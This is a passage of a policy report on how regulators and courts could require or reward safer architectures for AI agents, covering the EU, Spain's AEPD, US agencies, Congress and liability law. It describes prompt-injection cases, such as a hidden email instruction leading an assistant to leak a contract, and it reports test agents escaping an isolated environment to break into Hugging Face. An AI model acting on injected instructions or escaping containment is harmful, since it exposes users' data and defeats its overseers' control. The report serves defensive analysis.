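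The Spanish version is stricter than Meta's in two respects. Meta accepts reliable alternatives to a person's approval, but the AEPD mentions only human supervision in its first configuration. The third configuration excludes all personal data, including a sender's name and address. Taken literally, that exclusion would prevent almost any agent from answering strangers' email on its own. The AEPD also counts changes to the agent's own long-term memory as actions, so an agent could need supervision before it saves a note about a message.

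The AEPD calls the rule a good starting point for security but not enough for data protection. An agent that satisfies it could still use outdated information about someone, collect more data than it needs, or make a decision that the law reserves for a person. The guidance applies data minimisation to each step of a task. For example, an agent should not process the recipient's name while checking the grammar of a reply, or analyse the text while sending it.

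Other recommendations resemble architectures researchers have proposed. The AEPD advises strict separation between data and instructions, labels that record where content came from, lists of permitted tools, and fixed formats for the values an agent passes to them. It suggests that an administrator might set a task's main steps in advance and leave only the details to the agent. It says a person should approve irreversible actions, such as payments, and the user should expressly authorise transfers of data to third parties where the task calls for that control. The AEPD also warns organisations not to blame the human supervisor for faults in the system's design.

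None of this is binding in itself. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* (2026) notes that the document is not an enforcement ruling, and the AEPD calls it an introductory study. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to build data protection into their systems, and the AEPD can fine those that don't. A company that ignored the rule of 2 and then lost personal data through a prompt injection in an email would have trouble showing that it took proper care.

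There is no publicly known fine or order based on the Rule of 2, and no other regulator is publicly known to have copied it. This means little after less than ten months, because data protection investigations can take years.

The guidance mainly concerns organisations that use agents, such as the manager's employer in the email example. The employer may be unable to change how the assistant works, but it can choose a different product, and the AEPD advises organisations to choose agents that support its recommended controls. Vendors might respond to such customers much as software companies responded to "C2 by '92".

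### Technology neutrality and its cost to firms

The argument for the EU's approach is strong. Legislators finished the AI Act in 2024, when few companies used agents, so any design they prescribed would probably have suited chatbots. Technology-neutral wording lets Article 15 cover a hijacked agent without an amendment, much as England's broad fire rule covered plastic-cored panels. It also lets providers adopt a safer design as soon as someone invents it. And because agents with the same architecture do very different jobs, a uniform design rule would burden the meeting summariser as heavily as the recruitment agent.

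Firms object that they can't tell what would satisfy the law. The Digital Omnibus acknowledges that late standards and slow national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026 and described its thinking about them as "only preliminary". International standards organisations were preparing guidance that covers prompt injection, but following it would not create a presumption of conformity. Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to work out how to comply, but small ones may overspend or guess.

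Neutral wording also moves the choice of architecture from an elected parliament to technical committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, raised concerns with the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of the AI standards process. DIN, the German standards body, sells the cybersecurity draft from €149.80. In a 2024 case about toy safety standards, the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest in seeing harmonised standards can override the copyright claimed in them. The ruling doesn't give the public access to the meetings where experts negotiate a draft.

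These objections mostly concern the missing standards, and prescribing an architecture in the AI Act would be a drastic remedy. A harmonised standard could instead list acceptable designs for narrow jobs such as screening CVs, where strict separation is feasible, and specify the evidence a provider needs for any other design. An assessor could then check the agent's permissions against a published list instead of debating what "resilient" means. The EU could revise the list without amending the Act.

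The committees seem unlikely to revise the cybersecurity standard quickly enough. The Commission first requested the AI standards in May 2023, and three and a half years later this one is still a draft. Nannini and colleagues observe that two major surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late to influence the version they saw.

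## US and allied guidance, proposed bills and liability

Security agencies in the United States and allied countries have published advice on agent architecture that is more specific than anything in the AI Act, but developers don't have to follow it. Members of Congress have introduced several bills on agents. For now, lawsuits are a greater risk than design rules for an American developer whose agent causes harm.

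### The six-agency guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five partner agencies, and it came out on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). It contains more than a hundred recommendations for the developers, vendors and operators of agents. Some concern architecture and would be design standards if a law made them compulsory. Following the main ones would considerably change the manager's email assistant.

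| Recommendation | Effect on the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Separate agents by function and control each handoff | One agent reads mail and another sends it. |
| Define explicit control flows that limit the agent's planning | The developer fixes the sequence, such as read, draft, ask, send. |
| Give each agent its own cryptographic identity | The mail server can tell the assistant from the manager. |
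| Check identity and permission at every request | Permission granted at start-up isn't enough to open a contract later. |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | The assistant can't decide for itself that sending a contract is routine. |
| Stop agents from changing their own privileges or writing to logs | A hijacked assistant can't widen its access or erase the evidence. |

The agencies use the example of a customer support agent to show why permissions need to be checked repeatedly. The agent's operator gives it broad access at start-up and connects it to another company's scheduling tool. When an attacker takes over that tool, the agent keeps relying on the old permission decisions and opens account functions that should have needed a new check. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

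Most of the other recommendations concern process. Organisations should model likely threats, attack their own agents in tests, expand an agent's autonomy in stages, practise responding to incidents and decide who is legally accountable. If these became law, they would be management-based rules, and a company could follow all of them with almost any architecture.

Even the architectural advice is loose. The agencies recommend controls on handoffs between agents but don't specify which ones, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that hidden instructions can pass through a handoff between two agents that are each well protected. The agencies also advise that the agents themselves "consider the trust level of data sources" when making decisions. CaMeL assigns that check to ordinary software because a model can be manipulated into skipping it. The agencies also recommend having a second agent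 check new tasks against policy, but text that deceives one model may well deceive the other.

The agencies may have had little choice but to keep their guidance loose. They write that weaknesses in current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent architectures reliably. Regulators who accept that judgment would find it hard to justify requiring any one architecture.

### Keeping agents to low-risk tasks

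The agencies' simplest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that organisations consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. Until standards and tests mature, organisations should put being able to contain and reverse an agent's mistakes ahead of efficiency.

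This advice restricts what people use agents for, much as the AI Act's risk categories do. Taken literally, it rules out much of what businesses buy agents to do, including the manager's assistant, however well the developer builds it, because an inbox and a folder of contracts are both sensitive. The agencies seem to expect that many organisations won't comply, since they also recommend in the same document that several agents and a person all approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if organisations kept their agents to low-risk tasks.

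### NIST's work on agent identity

In January 2026 NIST asked the public for information on how to secure agents, and it later launched an initiative to develop standards for them. In February it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which proposes a project to show how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

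In an August blog post, *Back to the Future*, NIST staff discussed some of what they had learned. They warn that people often give an agent their own password or let it run under their own account. The agent can then do anything its user can, and the records don't show which of them acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, and credentials that expire quickly and cover only what the task needs. Many of the necessary standards already exist. Consumer agents are harder, because an online shop has no control over how a customer's agent identifies itself and may not be able to tell it from the customer.

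NIST's staff also warn of approval fatigue, which they compare to attackers sending someone login prompts until the person gives in and accepts one. As one possible remedy, they mention approved "flight plans", which resemble the plan-then-execute pattern.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that let software use an account without a password. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second post on agent identity, followed on 27 October.

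A separate identity would not have stopped the stranger from stealing the manager's contract, because the assistant would have identified itself correctly and had permission to open the file and send the mail. The separate identity would have given the company a better record of the theft. Narrow credentials could do more, for example by letting the assistant send mail only to addresses inside the company. A reader commented under the August post that an agent can drift away from what its user authorised even when every identity is known and every permission is valid.

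Responses to NIST differ on what the main problem is. SpruceID, a digital identity company, compares prompt injection to attempts to fool face recognition systems, whose designers expect such attempts and use several layers of protection. SpruceID argues that if an injection deceives an agent, a well-built "capability boundary" still limits what the agent can do. This argument is similar to the case for privilege separation.

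Others concentrate on who authorised an agent. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes a request for standards that tie an agent to the person it acts for. Existing bot-detection tools mostly aim to block automation, so a website can't easily distinguish a customer's agent from a criminal's. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, warns that agents need finer access controls than most organisations' systems yet provide. If so, a rule requiring detailed permission checks at every tool call would force many companies to replace their identity systems as well as their agents.

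### The October practices on rogue agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three months later, federal agencies published ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices are voluntary, but *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments.

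NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers every stage of an incident, from preparation to public reporting. The first practice is mostly about architecture. Companies should give agents only the access they need, confine communication between agents to intended channels, and run agents on single-use infrastructure. Where possible, agents should be able to reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway the company monitors. Companies should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit any weakness in these controls.

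Most of these measures apply to the agent's surroundings. A list of approved addresses works the same way whether the agent has one model or ten, so it wouldn't force developers to redesign the agent or give up as much flexibility as CaMeL requires. But it would work less well for an email assistant than in a test environment, because people expect to write to new correspondents.

The practices also address a different danger from the one in the six-agency guidance. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. According to a footnote, an agent hijacked by prompt injection is following instructions, so the injection would not count as the main cause of a control incident. The theft of the manager's contract would therefore fall outside the definition, though several of the recommended controls,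 such as least privilege, would still help against that kind of theft.

### Three bills in Congress

The Hugging Face break-in also gave new momentum to legislation. Three bills would affect agents. They would regulate different companies, and none prescribes how to divide an agent into parts.

| Bill | Who would have to act | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST, federal agencies and, in effect, federal contractors | Standards for deploying agents securely |
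| AI AGENT Act | Large online platforms and providers of consumer agents | Access for agents, with duties to protect users |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Leading AI companies | Obeying orders to shut down or slow dangerous models |

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. Sabin's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that NIST would have a year from enactment to write standards for verifying what agents do, testing their security and keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter. Organisations would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their agents. The standards would be voluntary for most companies, but the bill would press contractors bidding for new federal work to meet them. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes the aim as finding,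 monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and corporate networks.

Of the three bills, this one offers the most direct route to a federal standard for agent architecture, because NIST could include privilege separation in its advice on secure deployment, although the bill's list of topics would not require it to. An inventory and a log help a company discover that an agent has leaked a contract, but usually only after the leak. Even if Congress passed the bill this month, the standards would not be due until December 2027. Its supporters include the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which may hope to sell products that help customers meet the standards.

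Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes an earlier draft as a consumer protection measure also meant to increase competition. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the draft would require platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers to let a user's chosen agent do whatever the user could do. Warner's office (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must act much like a fiduciary, putting the user's interests first.

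According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Senator Warner's draft bill on AI agents would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), protect users' data, keep auditable records, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It would also bar them from using customers' data for advertising. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* adds that an agent could not pass its authority to other agents without the user's specific consent.

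Warner's bill makes one architectural choice, which is that agents would reach a platform through a separate interface. There, the platform could demand security measures and cut off a malicious agent. Many current agents operate the user's browser and appear to the website as the user. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address this design.

Certification could lead to more architectural requirements. The FTC would set requirements for bodies that certify agents, and authorities would presume that a certified provider complied unless someone showed otherwise. Harmonised standards have a similar effect in the EU. If certifiers required the part of an agent that reads web pages to be separate from the part that spends money, most providers would probably build their agents that way. But the duty to open platforms to outside agents would give attackers more ways in.

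A July bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models the department considers too dangerous, Sabin reports. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) connects the bill to the break-in. Such an order would apply to the model, not to the products built around it. If the government shut down the model behind the manager's assistant, the assistant would stop working even if its architecture were safe.

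Warner's bill went to the Senate commerce committee. Any of the three bills will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Sabin notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress. The administration has shown no interest in binding design rules. At a G20 meeting around the start of September, US officials urged other countries to take a hands-off approach and to avoid responding to security concerns with rules that change how AI products work.

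### Liability instead of design rules

Liability is the main alternative to a design rule. A court can make a developer pay when its email assistant leaks a contract, while leaving the developer to choose its own precautions. This is attractive because developers usually know more than regulators about what each precaution costs and how well it works. They can also change an agent's architecture as soon as they find a better one, without waiting for a rule change.

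Under US negligence law, a company is liable if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Applied to a single precaution, it makes a company careless if it omits the precaution when

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P*₀ is the chance of harm without it, *P*₁ is the chance of harm with it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

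Suppose an unprotected email assistant has a 1% chance each year of leaking a contract worth $500,000, and separating reading from sending would reduce this to 0.1%. The separation saves an expected $4,500 a year. Leaving it out is careless if it costs $2,000 a year in engineering and lost convenience, but reasonable if it stops the assistant from doing half its work and costs the company $10,000 a year in staff time. As protected designs get better at ordinary tasks, developers will find it harder to defend unprotected ones.

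The FTC applies a similar test. It can act against a business practice as unfair if the practice is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has used this power against companies with poor data security for about two decades, and could use it without a new law against a company whose agent leaks customers' data.

A company can be held liable for what its software tells customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

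California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, in a case that tests how far a developer's responsibility extends. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The agents acted without an attacker's instructions, so a ruling might not settle what developers owe the victims of prompt injection. But it could show whether judges will examine how a company contained its agents, including which networks the agents could reach and how they could communicate.

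### How a published architecture could become evidence

A published architecture can matter in court even if no law requires it. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand's court still held the owners liable, because reliable radios were cheap and a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The manager's company could similarly argue that designs such as Dual LLM and CaMeL were public when the vendor built the assistant.

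Official guidance can strengthen this argument. After hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times, the FTC accused it of unfair security practices, and Wyndham replied that nobody had told it what the law required. A federal appeals court rejected that defence in 2015, partly because the FTC had published a non-binding guide in 2007 that advised against many of the same practices.

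A lawyer for the manager's company could use the six-agency guidance in much the same way, since its examples of excessive permission include an email assistant with write access to any inbox. The vendor's lawyer could also cite it, because the agencies told organisations to keep agents away from sensitive tasks and the manager's company gave its assistant a folder of contracts. In many states, a court would reduce the damages if it found the company partly at fault.

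California can't rely on the October practices alone to show what OpenAI should have known in July. But it could point to the older NIST cybersecurity framework, which those practices draw on and which already included least privilege.

Published designs can also help injured people prove that a product was defective. In many states, they have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and a working example is much more persuasive than a theory about what the developer might have built. The developer could respond with evidence of how many ordinary tasks the alternative fails to complete. CaMeL, for example, failed some of the tasks in AgentDojo.

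Requiring a specific architecture would help the FTC write orders that survive in court. In 2018 an appeals court threw out the agency's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a reasonable security programme without explaining what the company had to do. For example, an order to remove the tool for sending messages from the component of an agent that reads email would be clear enough to enforce.

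### Where liability falls short

The economist Steven Shavell set out the conditions that favour each approach in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, but safety rules have the advantage when a company can't pay for the harm it causes or is likely to escape a lawsuit.

Agents meet both conditions that favour rules. A small developer may serve thousands of businesses and have almost no money to compensate them. Victims may never learn of a leak, because an email containing a stolen contract looks like any other sent message. Those who do must show that a hidden instruction caused it, and the thief is usually beyond reach.

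The manager's company would face other obstacles. Software contracts usually cap what a vendor has to pay. Many US courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, and US courts disagree about whether software is a product. An EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 counts software as a product, but only individuals can claim compensation under it.

It is also unclear who should pay for the theft, because the model's supplier, the assistant's developer and the manager's employer each made choices that contributed to it. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Warner's bill does not settle how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets a much more expensive one than expected.

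Shavell concluded that governments should often use both approaches, and some US states already combine them in cybersecurity. Since 2018, an Ohio company that reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's, has had a defence against certain lawsuits over stolen data. A legislature could offer the same protection to developers who use an approved agent architecture.

A legal defence for developers who use a listed architecture would be more feasible than a mandate, because a developer with an unusual product could use a different architecture and accept the risk of being sued. Compliance would mostly be checked after something had gone wrong, when lawyers could demand the design documents and pay experts to examine them. The main danger is that the list could become outdated, and developers would keep their defence for using an architecture that no longer protected customers from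 attackers. England's Class 0 standard similarly stayed in official guidance for years after a test had shown its weakness.

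## Checking whether a deployed agent has the required architecture

Someone has to check which products have a given architecture, whether the law requires it or only rewards developers who choose it. Suppose a regulator adopts this rule for email assistants: "No component that reads untrusted content may call a tool that sends data out." The vendor of the manager's assistant rebuilds the product to comply, using a loose version of the Dual LLM pattern. The reader model opens messages and has no tools, the planner model can call the sending tool, and a controller connects the two.

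### What the inspector has to establish

Let *U* be the set of components that read untrusted content, *S* the set of tools that can send data out, and *T*(*c*) the set of tools that component *c* can call. The assistant complies if, for every *c* in *U*,

*T*(*c*) ∩ *S* = ∅

In words, no component in *U* can call any tool in *S*. An inspector who has the three lists could check this in seconds, but drawing up the lists takes judgment. For example, a tool that opens web pages belongs in *S*, because the address it requests can contain text from a contract. A calendar tool that emails invitations also belongs in *S*.

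The planner is harder to classify because it never opens a message, but the controller may pass it the reader's summary. If anything derived from untrusted data stays untrusted, as in FIDES, the planner belongs in *U* and the assistant breaks the rule. If only the component that opens the message belongs in *U*, the assistant passes, even though a stranger's instruction could reach the planner in the summary. Unless the regulator specifies in the rule which definition applies, two inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

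### Documents, source code and settings

An inspector would probably begin with the vendor's architecture diagram, tool list and threat analysis. Reading them takes a day or two and gives the inspector a specific claim to test. But these documents, like the signed statements that US agencies used to collect from software suppliers, don't show that the product matches its description.

The source code shows how the controller decides whether to run a tool call, and whether a component can reach a tool by another route. The time this review takes depends on how much code enforces the rules. Jing built the separation-of-duties system from 1,635 lines of Python and a policy file with 17 rules, which one reviewer could read closely within days. A commercial assistant may spread the same decisions across far more code. Jing also cites a verification standard from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on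 software security, which requires ordinary software, not the model, to decide what an agent may access. An assistant fails that standard if the only thing stopping its reader from sending mail is a sentence in the reader's prompt.

Vendors may refuse to hand over their code. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities can demand the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to assess compliance and if documents and tests have proved insufficient.

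The code also leaves out settings stored elsewhere. For example, the reader might run under an account that the company's mail server allows to send messages. An inspector therefore has to check the accounts and keys that each component holds in the running system. This takes little work, because most servers can export their permission settings, but the export shows only the settings on the day it was made.

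### Conformance tests and attack tests

In a conformance test, the inspector would replace the reader's model with a short script that requests every sending tool in turn, as a completely hijacked model might. If the controller refuses every request, the restriction doesn't depend on the model behaving well. The script should also try disguised requests. Jing's benchmark contains 15 families of them, including alternative names for the same file and commands hidden inside other commands.

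Jing's policy gate returns the same decision on a proposed action whichever model proposes it. When Jing used three language models to judge the actions instead, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting that minimises randomness. An inspector who tests a restriction written into a prompt therefore has to run each case many times.

An engineer might need several days to write a conformance test, but rerunning it on a new version takes almost no effort. The vendor has to provide a way to swap the model for the script. The test misses any route the engineer didn't think of and any tool wrongly left out of *S*.

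Attack tests can find some of those routes, because skilled testers send hostile messages to the complete product and look for any leak. But a good result is weak evidence. If none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still, at the 95% confidence level, be as high as about

3 / *n*

An assistant that withstands 1,000 hostile messages in a test might still leak in up to 0.3% of cases, or up to 300 times a year if its customers receive 100,000 such messages. This estimate assumes that real attacks resemble the test, but attackers look for whatever the test left out. Expert attack testing can take weeks, and the vendor would have to pay for it again after major changes.

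Attack tests also measure whether an assistant resists attacks, which is slightly different from whether it complies. An assistant with no separation might pass if its model is strong, as the unprotected GPT-5.5 agents did in the experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues. Attacks might still succeed against a compliant assistant, for example if the reader gives the planner a false address and the planner sends the contract there.

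### Logs

A log of tool calls shows what the assistant did in ordinary use. One entry in which the reader calls the sending tool proves a violation, but a log without such entries is weaker evidence of compliance, partly because logs can be incomplete. Jing found that when two processes wrote to the same log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning, and with eight processes, 31.32% did. An inspector can test for missing records by triggering a known number of calls and counting the entries.

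The log must also identify who acted. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) deals with coding agents that run on engineers' laptops and use the engineers' own access to Amazon's cloud. Steele distinguishes an agent's actions from the engineer's by using labels that agents such as Claude Code and Codex attach to the programs they start. Steele considers this workable because agents are generally not malicious and don't try to hide. An inspector can't assume that of a hijacked agent, which might start a program without the label.

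Storing logs is fairly cheap, but a useful log of an email assistant contains private correspondence. The company would have to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation can show that the version the inspector examined is the one customers are using, which none of these checks does. It gives an outsider cryptographic proof of which software a distant computer is running. When the computer starts, a security chip calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The inspector sends the computer a random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The random number prevents the vendor from replaying an old answer. The inspector then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version.

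Apple already uses the technique for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. An iPhone sends data only to a server that proves it is running software on Apple's public list. Apple controls the phone, the server and the software, but few agent developers control all three. Alvarez (2026), in *GenAI Security*, outlines a broader scheme for agents, in which a chain of signatures would cover every model, file and action and lead back to a key in tamper-resistant hardware. The document describes a design and reports no results from use.

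Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is any good. If the approved version has a security flaw, the chip will still confirm that the approved version is running. The fingerprint usually doesn't cover the permissions on the customer's mail server or a model that runs on another firm's computers. Researchers with physical access to servers have also extracted the secret keys from some widely used chips. The vendor needs suitable hardware and has to publish a new fingerprint for every release, which is a burden for a product that changes weekly.

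### Complying in form only

A vendor can satisfy the wording of the rule by labelling dangerous content as trusted. Suppose the assistant treats all mail from the company's own addresses as trusted and lets the planner, which can send mail, read it directly. If a colleague forwards the fake delivery notice, the planner reads the hidden instruction as trusted content. To catch this, an inspector has to follow a marked piece of outside text through the system and check whether it is still labelled untrusted after someone forwards, saves or summarises it.

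A policy can also be too broad to stop anything. The sending tool might accept only "approved recipients", but the list might include every address at a popular webmail service. A customer may have widened the list for a good reason, since a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes. An inspector could test how broad the policy is by trying to send messages to several dozen addresses the company has never used and counting how many are blocked.

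A third weakness is the approval step, which most versions of the rule would probably allow as an exception. If the manager approves whatever the assistant proposes, the assistant still has an approval step, but the step adds no protection.

### Evidence on approval fatigue

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. In 105 of them, the user's review contributed to the problem. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to decide. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. The reports cover only problems, so they can't show how often approval works.

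Many prompts give users little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that show "Allow this action?" with no context, and warns that an "always allow" button reduces fatigue by quietly expanding what the agent may do. Even a detailed prompt may not be enough, because the danger can come from a combination of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a user needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. If the assistant asks to send "the attached summary" to the auditor, the manager can't tell from the prompt that the summary quotes a contract.

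Vendors have tried to ask users for permission less often. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the usual alternative is to have a language model review the actions, often with little or no user control. The inspector would then be back to testing a model's behaviour.

Approval records alone don't show whether people read the prompts. A manager who approves 99% of requests may be careless, or the assistant may be right 99% of the time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than greater trust in the agent. An inspector could learn more by planting a few harmless requests that a careful reader would refuse, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. This would test the manager as well as the product, so the regulator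 would have to decide how many wrong approvals it would take to hold the vendor responsible.

### Changes after approval

An assistant that passes every test in March may break the rule by June. Some changes are out of the vendor's hands.

| Change | Who makes it | Effect on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The reader gets a calendar tool. | Vendor or customer | The assistant breaks the rule if the tool can email invitations. |
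| The assistant saves a stranger's text as a note. | The assistant, during ordinary work | The planner may read the note weeks later and become a reader of untrusted content. |
| The reader's account gains the right to send mail. | Customer | The assistant breaks the rule if the reader can use that right, although its code is the same. |
| A new model replaces the old one. | Model supplier or vendor | The permissions stay the same, but old attack results may no longer apply. |

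Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change to the purpose for which the system was assessed also counts. If a customer makes the change and the system remains high-risk, the customer takes on the provider's legal duties. An employer that connects its recruitment agent to a new tool could therefore become the agent's provider without realising it.

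The definition works best for products that change through planned releases. An agent can also change between releases, as it accumulates memory or finds new ways to combine its tools. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioural drift and treat distinguishing expected adaptation from substantial modification as a compliance problem specific to agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift.

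The Act exempts changes to a continually learning system if the provider specified them in advance and covered them in the first assessment. A provider that described the planned changes very broadly, for instance as "use of any tool the customer connects", would have to show that the system complies with the Act whichever tool is connected. That would be difficult for a recruitment agent that depends on a model to behave well.

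An architecture rule could provide a clearer threshold by requiring a new check whenever a change adds a component to *U*, a tool to *S* or a permission to *T*(*c*). The calendar tool and the note would each trigger a check. A new model with the same permissions would not, although the vendor might still need to repeat its attack tests.

### Several firms, one agent

The manager's assistant combines a model from one company, software from another, tools from several more and settings that the manager's employer chose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of division throughout the market. Almost all of the 30 agents it examined rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect outside tools. HubSpot, for example, can't anticipate every use of its agent builder, and a business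 that deploys an agent built with it can't inspect the underlying model. The researchers warn that responsibility can be spread so widely that no single firm clearly bears it.

The assistant's vendor is the natural first target of the draft rule because it wrote the controller and chose the default permissions. The model's supplier matters less because the conformance test assumes that the model may do anything. Customers would have to answer for any settings they change later, since the vendor can't vouch for those. Toolmakers would need to declare whether their tools can send data out and announce any update that adds this ability.

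The EU AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with most of its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. An inspector could ask to see those agreements. The manager's assistant isn't normally high-risk, so its vendor might have no right to such information from a toolmaker.

### What outsiders can see today

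Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public documents and correspondence with developers. An outside inspector with the same material could check little of what the draft rule requires.

| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Product entirely closed source | 23 |
| Documented limits on tools' permissions or actions | 8 |
| Documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
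| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| Safety documentation specific to the agent | 4 |

The Index found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries. Missing information doesn't prove that an agent lacks a protection, and the researchers didn't test the products. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The Index describes the market on 31 December 2025, and individual products have probably changed a great deal since.

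Of the agents in the Index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attached a digital signature to its requests. This practice would help an inspector, because it let websites verify which agent had sent a request. Six other agents presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers.

### The access that assessors received in 2026

Two leading developers have since let outsiders see much more. In October 2026, Anthropic gave company equipment and access to its internal tools to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants evaluators to draw conclusions from information it can't publish.

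The first results show the limits of this arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and list important evidence it could not discuss, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

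OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's terms, which let assessors see source code, monitoring systems and technical documents where their work requires it. Someone inspecting an agent's architecture would need much the same material. But OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use, so they won't show which permissions a customer's agent has.

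These pilots are also small. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Checking one architecture rule would take far less work than studying whether a model might secretly undermine its developers. Even so, a regulator with thousands of agents to examine couldn't send a resident team to each vendor, and the slow evaluations of the 1980s suggest that trying to do so would cause delays.

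Critics say OpenAI gives assessors less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo's team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently.

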